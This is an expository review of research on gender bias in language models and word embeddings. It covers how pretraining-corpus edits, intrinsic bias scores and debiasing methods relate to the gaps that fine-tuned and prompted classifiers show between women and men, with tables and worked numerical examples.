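Retraining GloVe many times is feasible, but retraining a large language model from scratch is much more expensive. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took 33,500 GPU-hours. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved money by repeating only the last part of training. Their series of models suits this approach because they kept checkpoints from throughout training and a record of the exact order of the training text.

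The researchers took four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of each model's training. This is 7% of training, or roughly the last 10,000 of 143,000 steps. They kept the text and its order the same but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the pronouns over the last 21% of training. They edited all the text in these stretches, whether or not it mentioned a job.

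They scored the models on WinoBias, the test set about occupational stereotypes. The original task is to identify who a pronoun refers to, but they changed it to a choice between two pronouns. For example, an item might describe a mechanic who greets a receptionist and asks the receptionist for directions, with "him" and "her" as the options for replacing the second "the receptionist". The score is the share of items on which the model gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability, so 0.5 means no bias.

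The score fell for every model. The largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. Scores on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs also fell for all four sizes, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. Biderman and colleagues plot these results without printing the values, so it is hard to state exactly how far the scores fell. The models became only slightly worse at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

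This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text affect the measured bias, but besides changing the link between jobs and gender, the swap made feminine pronouns far more common overall. If the edited model had learned to answer "her" every time, and "her" were the stereotyped answer to half the questions, the model would score 0.5 and look unbiased. A general preference for "her" could explain some of the fall, but it could not easily explain why the largest model dropped below 0.5. That drop suggests that the largest model also learned something about particular jobs. One possibility is that the swap changed text about mechanics much more than text about nurses, because nurses were often "she" already.

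The swap also produced a lot of odd text, in which fathers and kings are called "she". A balanced edit would have avoided the first problem. Counterfactual data augmentation, for example, keeps the original documents and adds swapped copies.

### Late edits and early learning

The timing of the Pythia edits is informative because models acquire most of their bias early. Yahia and colleagues found that the bias scores of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose most sharply in the first 6.8% of pretraining and then levelled off. This finding alone does not show that bias is fixed early or that later text has little effect.

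Bias probably levels off during training because the same patterns keep appearing in the text, not because the model can no longer change. Swapping pronouns in the last 7% of training still moved Pythia's scores, even though the program was by then making much smaller adjustments to the models than it had earlier. The models had also already processed the same documents with their original pronouns, because the corpus in this version of Pythia is small enough that training went through it about one and a half times.

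Biderman and colleagues measured the models right after training them on the edited text, when its influence was probably strongest. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted through further training on ordinary text.

### Swapping pronouns near the start

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more selective swap in OLMo 2's training text, near the beginning of training. They first gave the model 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences. Each sentence mentions two jobs and a pronoun, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun's gender. The model had to say which job the pronoun referred to. The team kept the pairs that the model got right with the pronoun that matched the stereotype and wrong with the other one.

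They then looked for documents that mentioned the jobs in those pairs. In one experiment, they changed all the masculine pronouns to feminine ones in documents that mentioned a mostly male job. In a separate experiment, they did the reverse for mostly female jobs. As in an ordinary co-occurrence count, the pronoun did not have to refer to the person with the job. They used a grammar program to help choose between "her" and "hers" and between "him" and "his".

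| Model | Training steps | Jobs | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 5,500 to 6,000 | Mostly male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 5,500 to 6,000 | Mostly female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,000 to 2,150 | Mostly male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,000 to 2,150 | Mostly female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

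The percentages refer to the text in those steps, not to the whole corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias as the model's accuracy on stereotyped sentences minus its accuracy on the others. This bias fell in all four experiments but did not disappear. The smaller model was more biased and improved more. As with Pythia, the paper shows the amounts only in a chart.

This design avoids the main weakness of the Pythia experiment. The test sentence supplies the pronoun and the model chooses the job, so it cannot improve its score just by preferring "her". The result also held for swaps in both directions.

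A model this early in training gets many answers right or wrong by luck. Because the team chose only pairs on which the model looked biased, it would probably look less biased on them in a second test even with no edits. The team therefore also retrained each model on the original text and compared the edited models with these. They repeated every run three times because runs with the same starting point and the same text still gave slightly different models, which the team attributes to the way training is divided among many processors. The smallest group has only 18 sentence pairs, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

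### Why some bias remained

Some of the remaining bias in OLMo 2 probably came from text the model had learned from before the edited steps. The swap also left words such as "woman", "Mr" and "husband" in place, and these link jobs to gender too.

An experiment on facts in the same paper suggests that co-occurrence explains only part of what a model learns. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that OLMo 2 had just learned, such as the capital of France, and replaced the recent documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris". Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a program that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either word suppressed the learning completely, but this affected between 17% and 44% of the documents, compared with less than 5% for the first edit.

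The model therefore learned partly from co-occurrence and partly from other documents about France or Paris. If models learn gender associations in the same way, counting job words near pronouns measures only part of what teaches them stereotypes.

The OLMo 2 edits took place very early in pretraining. Step 6,000 is only about 0.3% of the way through for the smaller model, so the effect might fade over the rest of pretraining on unedited text. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their results show about a finished model. Editing the text throughout pretraining would settle whether the effect lasts, but it would cost much more.

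### Text with a known gender balance

Nobody knows exactly how much bias a model should learn from ordinary text, so Schröder and colleagues wrote their own. They gave each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun, such as 60% for "nurse". They put the occupations into 30 template sentences, chose the pronouns at random according to those probabilities, and trained BERT further to predict the hidden pronouns.

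They repeated this with 66 sets of probabilities. Some sets made most jobs male or most jobs female, and some made the differences between jobs larger or smaller. They made five models for each set, 330 in total. To check that a model had learned the probabilities in its training text, they tested it on 20 new templates. They kept it only if its probabilities for male and female pronouns matched the training text well (r² above 0.7).

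They then checked whether cosine-based scores could recover the gender balance of each occupation. The WEAT score for single words had an average r² of about 0.4 with the training text, but it worked well for some models and badly for others. DirectBias, applied to one word at a time, had an r² of about 0.1. For a third score, the mean average cosine similarity (MAC), it was near 0. MAC averages a word's distance from all the gendered words without comparing the female ones with the male ones, so it unsurprisingly fails to detect a difference between them.

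DirectBias seems to have done badly because it uses principal component analysis to find the gender direction. The team proposed a score called SAME, which instead uses the average of the differences between male and female words. For single words, SAME tracked the training text exactly as well as WEAT. The directions found by the two methods were about 11 degrees apart in models where DirectBias and SAME performed similarly, and about 18 degrees apart where DirectBias did much worse.

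The models had demonstrably learned the gender balance of the text, yet the best cosine score accounted for less than half of the variation between jobs. An unchanged cosine score after a corpus edit is therefore weak evidence that the model has not changed.

The fill-in-the-blank test did much better, but it is the same task the models had just been trained on, and the team had already discarded the models that did badly on it. Short template sentences are also much simpler than real text, where gender shows up in many words besides pronouns.

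The cosine scores were even worse at detecting whether a model leaned towards one gender across all occupations. Only one score, a version of SAME designed to measure this overall lean, was significantly related to it, with an r² of 0.21. A cosine-based test could therefore largely miss a shift like the one in OLMo 7B, which associated most jobs with men more strongly than its training text did.

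## Whether bias scores predict how a classifier treats women and men

If a bias score taken before fine-tuning predicted how differently a classifier would treat women and men, a hospital could compare pretrained models, or check its own notes, and reject the worst before paying to build and test a classifier. For fine-tuned classifiers, though, model-level scores have mostly been poor predictors. In one large test on occupations, a simple count from the task corpus was a better predictor. A model's biases carry over much more closely when people prompt it instead of fine-tuning it.

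### Two tasks in two languages

Researchers long assumed that less biased embeddings would lead to less biased applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, and knew of no research confirming the assumption. They tested it with hundreds of trained models.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. They ran it in English and tested it on WinoBias, where the gap is the difference in performance between sentences that match a job stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For the English version, they labelled 10,000 tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither, and compared the detector's performance on the first two groups. Each experiment had the same steps:

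1. Train embeddings with word2vec or with fastText, a similar method that also uses fragments of each word's spelling.
2. Calculate a WEAT effect size.
3. Build the application on these embeddings, without letting its training alter them, and measure the gap in precision or recall (the true-positive rate).
4. Make the embeddings more or less biased, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Calculate the correlation between the WEAT scores and the gaps.

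The researchers changed the embeddings' bias in two ways. First, they deleted sentences from the training text, at most 5% of it. Deleting stereotyped sentences, such as one about a woman who is a housekeeper, lowers the bias, and deleting counter-stereotyped ones raises it. Second, they adjusted the finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to lower the bias, or the reverse to raise it.

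| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Moderate positive correlation | No correlation |
| English hate speech | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech against women | No correlation | Negative correlation for precision |

The English hate-speech result combines two opposite patterns. Lower WEAT scores went with smaller gaps in recall when the team adjusted the finished embeddings, but with larger gaps when they deleted sentences. A fall in WEAT could therefore accompany either fairer or less fair treatment of women and men, depending on how the score was lowered.

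The embedding method also affected the gender gap in precision before any adjustment. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

### Matching the word lists to the task

One possible explanation is that the two measures covered different stereotypes. The WEAT lists covered careers and family, maths and arts, and science and arts, while WinoBias covers particular jobs. An embedding can link men with maths without linking women with secretarial work.

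Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with matched lists. For coreference, they gave WEAT the stereotyped jobs from WinoBias, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used PMI to find words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets aimed at each gender, then chose among these by hand. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1 (a combination of the two):

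| Task and embeddings | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, word2vec | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, fastText | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, word2vec | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, fastText | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |

Matching the word lists made a large difference for coreference, but Katô and Miyao matched the lists they used to alter the embeddings as well as the lists they used to measure them. With the standard lists, they had mainly moved words about careers, maths and arts. The WinoBias jobs may have barely moved, which would have left little change in the gap for WEAT to predict. With the matched lists, they moved the jobs themselves. The high correlations show that pushing "secretary" away from "she" affects how a system interprets "she" in a sentence about a secretary. They are weaker evidence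 that WEAT could help someone choose between two ordinary embeddings. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the coreference systems had an F1 gap of about 0.1.

The hate-speech correlations stayed weak, although they had the expected signs. If embeddings link hateful words with men, a detector should flag too many tweets aimed at men, which raises its recall for those tweets and lowers its precision. The correlations were positive for recall and negative for precision, but only one of these four, at 0.33, was statistically significant.

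Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference is a special case because WinoBias, like WEAT, tests which job goes with which gendered word. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends on the whole tweet, and a hateful word doesn't always make it hateful. Diagnosis from a patient's notes is probably similar, since one word seldom determines the diagnosis.

### The pretrained model or the task corpus

Steed and colleagues coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into the finished classifier and cause harm. They tested it by fine-tuning RoBERTa to predict 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They removed the pronouns first, so the classifier could respond to gender only through proxies such as "mother".

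Before fine-tuning, they gave each occupation a fill-in-the-blank score for its association with "she" or "he". Afterwards, they calculated the ratio of the true-positive rates for women and men. Across occupations, the scores and the logarithms of the ratios had a correlation of 0.43, which looks like evidence of transfer. But both could reflect something else, such as the share of women among the biographies for each job. To separate the two influences, the team fitted an equation of this form:

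log(true-positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × model-level score + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments for the template and model version

The share of women in the task corpus had a much larger effect than the model-level score. A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. A 0.3 drop in the model-level score, about as much as debiasing achieved for "nurse", was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the unexpected direction.

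The team also trained a classifier from random weights instead of RoBERTa's pretrained ones. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary classifier, so the biographies alone were enough to produce nearly the same pattern. Debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning also changed little, and the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one.

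The share of women, a simple corpus-level measure, predicted the gap better than the model-level score did. But when the team balanced the numbers of women and men within each occupation, the gaps hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the originals). Even with equal numbers, the biographies of female and male surgeons, for example, can still differ in the words around the job.

Pretraining mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the task corpus. The original pattern of false alarms then disappeared in a classifier without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09) but remained in one built on pretrained RoBERTa (0.93), presumably because RoBERTa had already learned how people use those terms on the web.

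### A worked example with biased labels

Suppose the hospital's patients with coronary artery disease have one of two complaints, chest pain or fatigue. In the past, doctors recognized the disease in patients with chest pain but usually missed it in patients with fatigue. The labels on the notes record what the doctors concluded, so a classifier fine-tuned on them learns to flag chest pain and ignore fatigue.

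The hospital tests this classifier on 100 women and 200 men whose disease a later scan confirmed. Of these patients, 60 women and 160 men had complained of chest pain. BERT's fill-in-the-blank score for heart disease is 1.10 in favour of "he", which corresponds to a tripling of the odds. The hospital then debiases BERT, halving the score to 0.55, and fine-tunes it again on the same labels.

| | Original | After debiasing BERT | After correcting the labels instead |
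|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level score | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Sick women flagged | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Sick men flagged | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |

Debiasing changes nothing for patients, because the classifier still learns from the old labels to ignore fatigue. The last column shows what happens if most of the patients with fatigue in the training notes actually had the disease. With correct labels, the classifier learns to flag patients with fatigue too, and the gap closes while BERT's score stays at 1.10.

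The classifier in this example never uses a patient's gender. It does worse on women because 40% of the sick women complain of fatigue, compared with only 20% of the sick men. The hospital can measure the full gap only because it used scans. If doctors had caught a third of the sick patients with fatigue, their records would list about 73 of the women and 173 of the men as sick. Measured against those records, the classifier would have true-positive rates of 82% for women and 92% for men, which is half the full gap.

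A real classifier would draw on more than two complaints, and some of BERT's own associations might remain after fine-tuning, so debiasing could help a little.

### Comparing pretrained models with one another

Someone choosing a pretrained model needs to know whether models with higher bias scores produce worse classifiers. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured bias in the models themselves using methods that included the fill-in-the-blank score and a version of WEAT for contextual embeddings. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic text in two datasets and measured how often each classifier wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned a particular group. They also rated the tone and toxicity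 of text generated by some of the models.

For gender, the correlations between these two model-level measures and the classifiers' results ranged from −0.12 to 0.26. Few of the correlations for gender, race and religion were both positive and statistically significant. Delobelle and colleagues also concluded that existing model-level measures do not correlate with unfair allocations in later tasks.

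Matching the words helped here too, but unevenly. The contextual WEAT had compared pleasant words with unpleasant ones, so Cao and colleagues replaced them with toxic and non-toxic words. For gender, the test's correlation with the toxicity of the text the models generated rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For the two classifiers, the correlation reached only 0.04 and 0.17.

These results are uncertain because the study included few models. Only 12 of the 19 were suitable for the writing test, and with 12 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The team also compared how much scores varied between groups without regard to direction, so a classifier that wrongly flags comments about women could get the same result as one that wrongly flags comments about men.

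### The people in the text and the people using the system

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that nobody should expect word associations to predict whether a system works less well for one group of users than for another, whoever the text is about. On this view, the coreference experiments above did not test fairness, because they compared sentences about women and men instead of sentences written by them.

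In their thought experiment, four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, post comments online. Southerners use "northern" as an insult, and northerners never use the word. A classifier that sorts comments by sentiment learns that "northern" is negative. Debiasing the classifier to treat the word as neutral doesn't help northerners, and it makes the classifier misread comments by southerners. Removing a bias about a group improves performance for its members only if they use the affected words more often than other people, or in a different way. The paper reviews evidence that they often don't. In one study of Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user was a young woman.

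The team then compared 13 models on three measures of occupational bias. They also tested how well each model predicted the words that women and men had chosen to complete sentences. The basic version of RoBERTa was among the most biased on the fill-in-the-blank score, but its accuracy differed by only 0.14 points between women and men.

The paper reports only the direction of the correlations. The correlation between the size of the fill-in-the-blank score and the size of the accuracy gap, calculated from the paper's printed results, is about −0.04. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.52, so the data are consistent with no correlation or a moderate one in either direction.

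The argument also applies less well to a hospital, where doctors write notes about the patients the system is supposed to serve, and a wrong prediction harms those patients.

### Film reviews and the opposite conclusion

In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) traced bias mainly to the pretrained model. They fine-tuned seven models of the BERT family to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained each model separately on the original reviews, on reviews without gendered words, and on a balanced set containing a female and a male version of every review. They repeated this with three lists of gendered words (5, 17 and 341 pairs), producing 63 classifiers.

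To measure bias, the researchers made a female and a male version of each test review and compared the sentiment ratings each classifier gave the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was highly significant in 57 classifiers. Of these, 41 rated the male versions higher and 16 rated the female versions higher.

The table gives the average size of the difference, ignoring direction, when only pronouns changed:

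| Pretrained model | Original reviews | Pronouns removed | Pronouns balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| BERT, large | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| ALBERT, large | 0.0086 | 0.0049 | 0.0016 |

Editing the task corpus made little difference to most models' bias, and the choice of pretrained model mattered more. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came from the pretrained models. ALBERT is an exception, since balancing the pronouns cut its bias by about 80%. Removing the words on the 17-pair list reversed the direction of the large ALBERT model's bias.

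The effects are also tiny. The largest average, 0.0172, is less than two hundredths of the scale, so it would change the label of very few reviews. Bias from the pretrained model does not necessarily come from its pretraining corpus. The paper describes the seven models' pretraining text as similar, so the differences in bias between the models are probably due more to size and design.

### Why the studies disagree

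The tasks probably differ in how strongly their labels correlate with gender. Biographies of nurses are mostly about women, so a model that learns to recognize nurses also learns patterns common in text about women. A good film review is probably not much more likely than a bad one to mention women, so fine-tuning on reviews should do little to change what the model has already learned about "she". The toxicity experiment supports this explanation, because deleting the relevant words from the task corpus also left a pretrained model's associations largely intact.

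The two studies also measured different kinds of gap. In the film study, Jentzsch and Turan changed the gendered words and measured how the classifier responded. In the biography study, Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, so their gap came from the remaining differences between the texts. A pretrained association with the word "she" would show up readily in the first test, but only indirectly in the second.

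Bias signals are also weaker in realistic text than in artificial test sentences. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats bias tests as a detection problem. Detection was perfect on artificial sentence pairs (1.0, where 0.5 is guessing) but scored between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text. The paper offers this gap as one reason model-level scores predict a system's behavior in use so poorly.

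### Lowering the score and fine-tuning again

Changing a model's bias before fine-tuning is a more direct test than comparing unrelated models. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that if a model is first fine-tuned to reduce bias, a classifier made by fine-tuning it again on another task can still be less biased.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, ran such a test on three newer models. Their model-level score is the difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They retrained the models to reduce this difference, then fine-tuned them on short descriptions of people from three datasets about employment, income and credit. The descriptions stated each person's sex. The table shows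 the model-level score and the equalized-odds gap for each dataset, before and after the retraining:

| Model | Model-level score | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 to 0.059 | 0.275 to 0.265 | 0.300 to 0.280 | 0.130 to 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 to 0.092 | 0.258 to 0.244 | 0.315 to 0.280 | 0.221 to 0.167 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 to 0.029 | 0.318 to 0.288 | 0.399 to 0.362 | 0.214 to 0.109 |

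The model-level scores fell by 85% to 93%, but the gaps for employment and income fell by only 4% to 11%. The credit results were erratic, perhaps because that dataset is much smaller. The gap almost doubled for Llama and halved for Phi. Across all the settings, the improvements were statistically significant. Some bias therefore seems to transfer, but the size of the fall in the score is a poor guide to how much the classifier will improve.

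### Prompting leaves the model unchanged

Prompting changes a model's instructions but not its learned weights, so one would expect more of its bias to persist. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this using the same measure before and after prompting. They gave four models WinoBias sentences that mention two jobs and a pronoun. In the model-level test, they checked which job the model assigned a higher probability as the continuation. In the prompted test, they asked a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

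Their score for a job is the percentage of sentences with a male pronoun in which the model chooses that job, minus the percentage with a female pronoun. If a model chose "mechanic" for 70% of male pronouns and 30% of female ones, the score would be 40. Across 40 jobs, scores before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The average size of the scores, ignoring direction, changed more:

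| Model | Before prompting | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon, 40 billion parameters | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

In the larger Llama model, prompting cut the average by about half or more, but the order of the jobs barely changed. The correlation predicts which jobs a model will stereotype, but not how strongly.

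The 0.94 also overstates how well a model-level score would predict bias in a new application. The two tests use the same sentences and the same model, so the second is close to a repeat of the first. Half the sentences are ambiguous about whom the pronoun refers to, and most of the bias appeared in those. When prompted without examples, the smaller Llama model scored 48.7 on the ambiguous sentences but only 7.3 on those where grammar determines the referent.

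Prompting does not fully explain the close match. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, which does change a model's weights, and found correlations of 0.98 or higher. Further training therefore does not necessarily erase bias. The weak correlations in the fine-tuning studies probably come more from gender patterns in the task labels, and from using different measures before and after fine-tuning, than from the further training itself.

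A strongly worded prompt can reverse the correlation between bias scores and how a classifier treats women and men. When the researchers began each prompt for the smaller Llama model by stating the opposite of the usual stereotypes, the correlation became −0.62, but with the same approach it was still 0.87 in Falcon.

Research from 2026 is still divided. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that the status a model associates with a group does not reliably predict bias in its decisions. *RPAM* (2026) proposes a measure of association that predicts later outputs well. Its results are for GPT-2, GPT-Neo and T5-small, which are all old, small models.

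Tests of a model's outputs also give conflicting results. When *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten of them to ten leading models, the tests detected bias but ranked the models differently. No single score could predict all ten rankings, so anyone who wants a prediction first has to decide which gap between women and men matters in their application.

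## Removing gender bias from the data or from the model

When a classifier performs differently for women and men, developers can edit the task corpus and retrain the classifier, or alter the pretrained model it is built on. Editing the corpus has worked better, although every kind of edit leaves some clues to gender in the text. Altering the model often lowers its bias score but does little to reduce the classifier's errors.

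### Predicting occupations from biographies

Many of the experiments use Bias in Bios, a dataset of 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it by searching a large web archive for lines that open with a name and a phrase such as "is a nurse". Professors are the largest group (118,400) and rappers the smallest (1,406). A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence.

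The simplest of the team's three classifiers used only the words a biography contained. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across the three classifiers, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap in identification rates (the rate for women minus the rate for men) was 0.82 to 0.86.

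The team then removed first names from the test biographies and swapped male and female pronouns and titles. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Of the female rappers whom the simplest classifier recognized as rappers only after the swap, it had previously labeled 14.7% as models.

### Editing one biography

Take an invented biography that begins "Maria Lopez is a surgeon." The classifier never gets that sentence. The table shows what it learns from after each kind of edit:

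| Method | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | She trained in Boston, where her husband also works. Maria coaches softball and chairs a network for women in medicine. |
| Deleting gendered words | Trained in Boston, where husband also works. Coaches softball and chairs a network for women in medicine. |
| Swapping | The original, plus a copy: He trained in Boston, where his wife also works. Mark coaches softball and chairs a network for men in medicine. |
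| Rebalancing | The original, with fewer biographies of male surgeons or repeated ones of female surgeons |

One way to reduce gender bias in training data is to delete words that reveal a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues' list covers the person's first name, pronouns, and "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". A longer list would catch "husband" and "women", but hardly anyone would think of adding "softball", which can also hint at gender. Another method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each text with the gendered words swapped and the occupation label, such as "surgeon", unchanged. Swapping can produce odd text, such as a reference to a network for men in medicine, when few such networks exist.

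Suppose the corpus has 150 biographies of female surgeons and 850 of male surgeons. Deletion does not change those numbers. Swapping gives 1,000 female and 1,000 male versions. Rebalancing by subsampling removes 700 of the men's biographies, while oversampling repeats the women's until there are 850.

A dataset can have too few examples for subsampling. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses the biographies of attorneys and paralegals from Bias in Bios, and only 173 of the paralegals in the training data are men, while 973 are women. The experiment needed 1,100 biographies per occupation in chosen proportions of women and men, so the researchers made the missing ones by changing the gender in existing biographies.

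### How proxies take over

Deleting the gendered words reduced the gender gaps that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each occupation (0.71 to 0.74). The team also trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the edited text, using equal numbers of women and men from each occupation. Its accuracy reached 68.2%. The most predictive remaining words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The neural network that predicted occupations gave "women" more weight once the pronouns were gone.

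For example, suppose 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons in a corpus are women, and "softball" appears in 10% of women's biographies and 1% of men's, whatever their job. Then the word appears in 8.2% of nurses' biographies (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%) and 2.8% of surgeons'. When the biographies include pronouns, "softball" adds no evidence about occupation, because the pronouns already reveal the person's gender. When the pronouns are removed, "softball" becomes evidence for nurse over surgeon by a factor of 2.9, which counts against Maria Lopez.

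Swapping doesn't prevent this, because each copy keeps both "softball" and the label, so the word is still 2.9 times as common among nurses. Rebalancing gives each job equal numbers of women and men, so "softball" appears in 5.5% of biographies in both jobs. This helps less when women's biographies say less about the job than men's do, or describe different specialties.

None of these edits corrects a wrong label. If recruiters had marked capable women as unsuitable, a copy of a woman's application with the gendered words swapped would still be labelled unsuitable. A classifier trained on both versions would stop responding to "she", but it would still rate applicants lower for using other words found in those women's applications.

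Deleting words only from the training text can also backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues gave the network trained without "she" some biographies that contained the word. It placed more attention on "she" than the network trained with the word had. They attributed this to the word embeddings, which let a network use words that were absent from its training text. Deleting the words from new texts as well would avoid this.

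### What the model keeps after the data change

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov compared deletion with rebalancing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each version of the biographies, using ten random seeds. Then they froze the model and retrained only its final layer, on the original biographies. If an edit had taken gender out of the model, the gap should have stayed small. The table gives the gap in true-positive rates, averaged over the 28 occupations without regard to direction:

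| Training data | Accuracy | Average gap, in points | Average gap after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Gendered words deleted | 85.1% | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Oversampled | 85.2% | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 86.1% | 5.7 | 7.7 |

Subsampling narrowed the gap most without reducing accuracy, as the softball example would suggest. Oversampling narrowed it much less. The team's explanation is that repeating the same few biographies makes the model more likely to learn their incidental details.

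Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies hardly changed the gaps, but they measured this with a correlation, which would stay high even if every gap shrank by the same proportion. They also removed the pronouns before balancing, so balancing had less bias left to remove.

Retraining the final layer on the original data removed much of the benefit of subsampling. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women rose from 0.32 to 0.70, close to its value without any debiasing. Gender was still nearly as easy to extract from the subsampled model as from the original one, and the final layer had only learned not to use it. Deletion changed the model more, and retraining the final layer afterward barely affected the gaps. A probe identified a person's gender 90.7% of the time with the original biographies and 68.8% after deletion.

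A version of WEAT for contextual embeddings did not detect these differences. It gave 0.22 for the original and subsampled models and 0.23 after deletion.

Subsampling may be enough for a classifier that nobody intends to change, but retraining the model for another task can bring the bias back.

Orgad and colleagues had more lasting success with swapping in coreference resolution. Swapping cut the difference in performance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3, and the difference rose only to 3.7 after retraining. The system also did slightly better on ordinary text. Working out whom "she" refers to depends heavily on the pronoun, so the model probably has fewer proxies for gender to use than it does in a biography.

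### Removing the gender direction

The oldest treatment for a model comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. It subtracts from each supposedly neutral word the part of its embedding that lies along the gender direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's embedding and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. In this example, each of the four occupations from the WEAT example has a third number, which is high for words used similarly to "caregiver" and "receptionist". "She" is (0, 1, 0), "he" is (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96, 0.90).

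1. Subtract "he" from "she" to get (−1, 1, 0), and scale it to length 1. This gives g = (−0.71, 0.71, 0).
2. Multiply "nurse" by g, coordinate by coordinate, and add up: −0.71 × 0.28 + 0.71 × 0.96 = 0.48.
3. Multiply g by 0.48 to get (−0.34, 0.34, 0), the gendered part of "nurse".
4. Subtract this from "nurse", which leaves (0.62, 0.62, 0.90).

"Nurse" is now equally close to "she" and "he". So are the other three:

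| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96, 0.90) | (0.62, 0.62, 0.90) |
| librarian | (0.60, 0.80, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.70, 0.50) |
| surgeon | (0.80, 0.60, −0.40) | (0.70, 0.70, −0.40) |
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28, −0.80) | (0.62, 0.62, −0.80) |

A WEAT-style score computed with "she" and "he" would be zero for every word, but the third number still separates the two stereotypically female jobs from the two stereotypically male ones.

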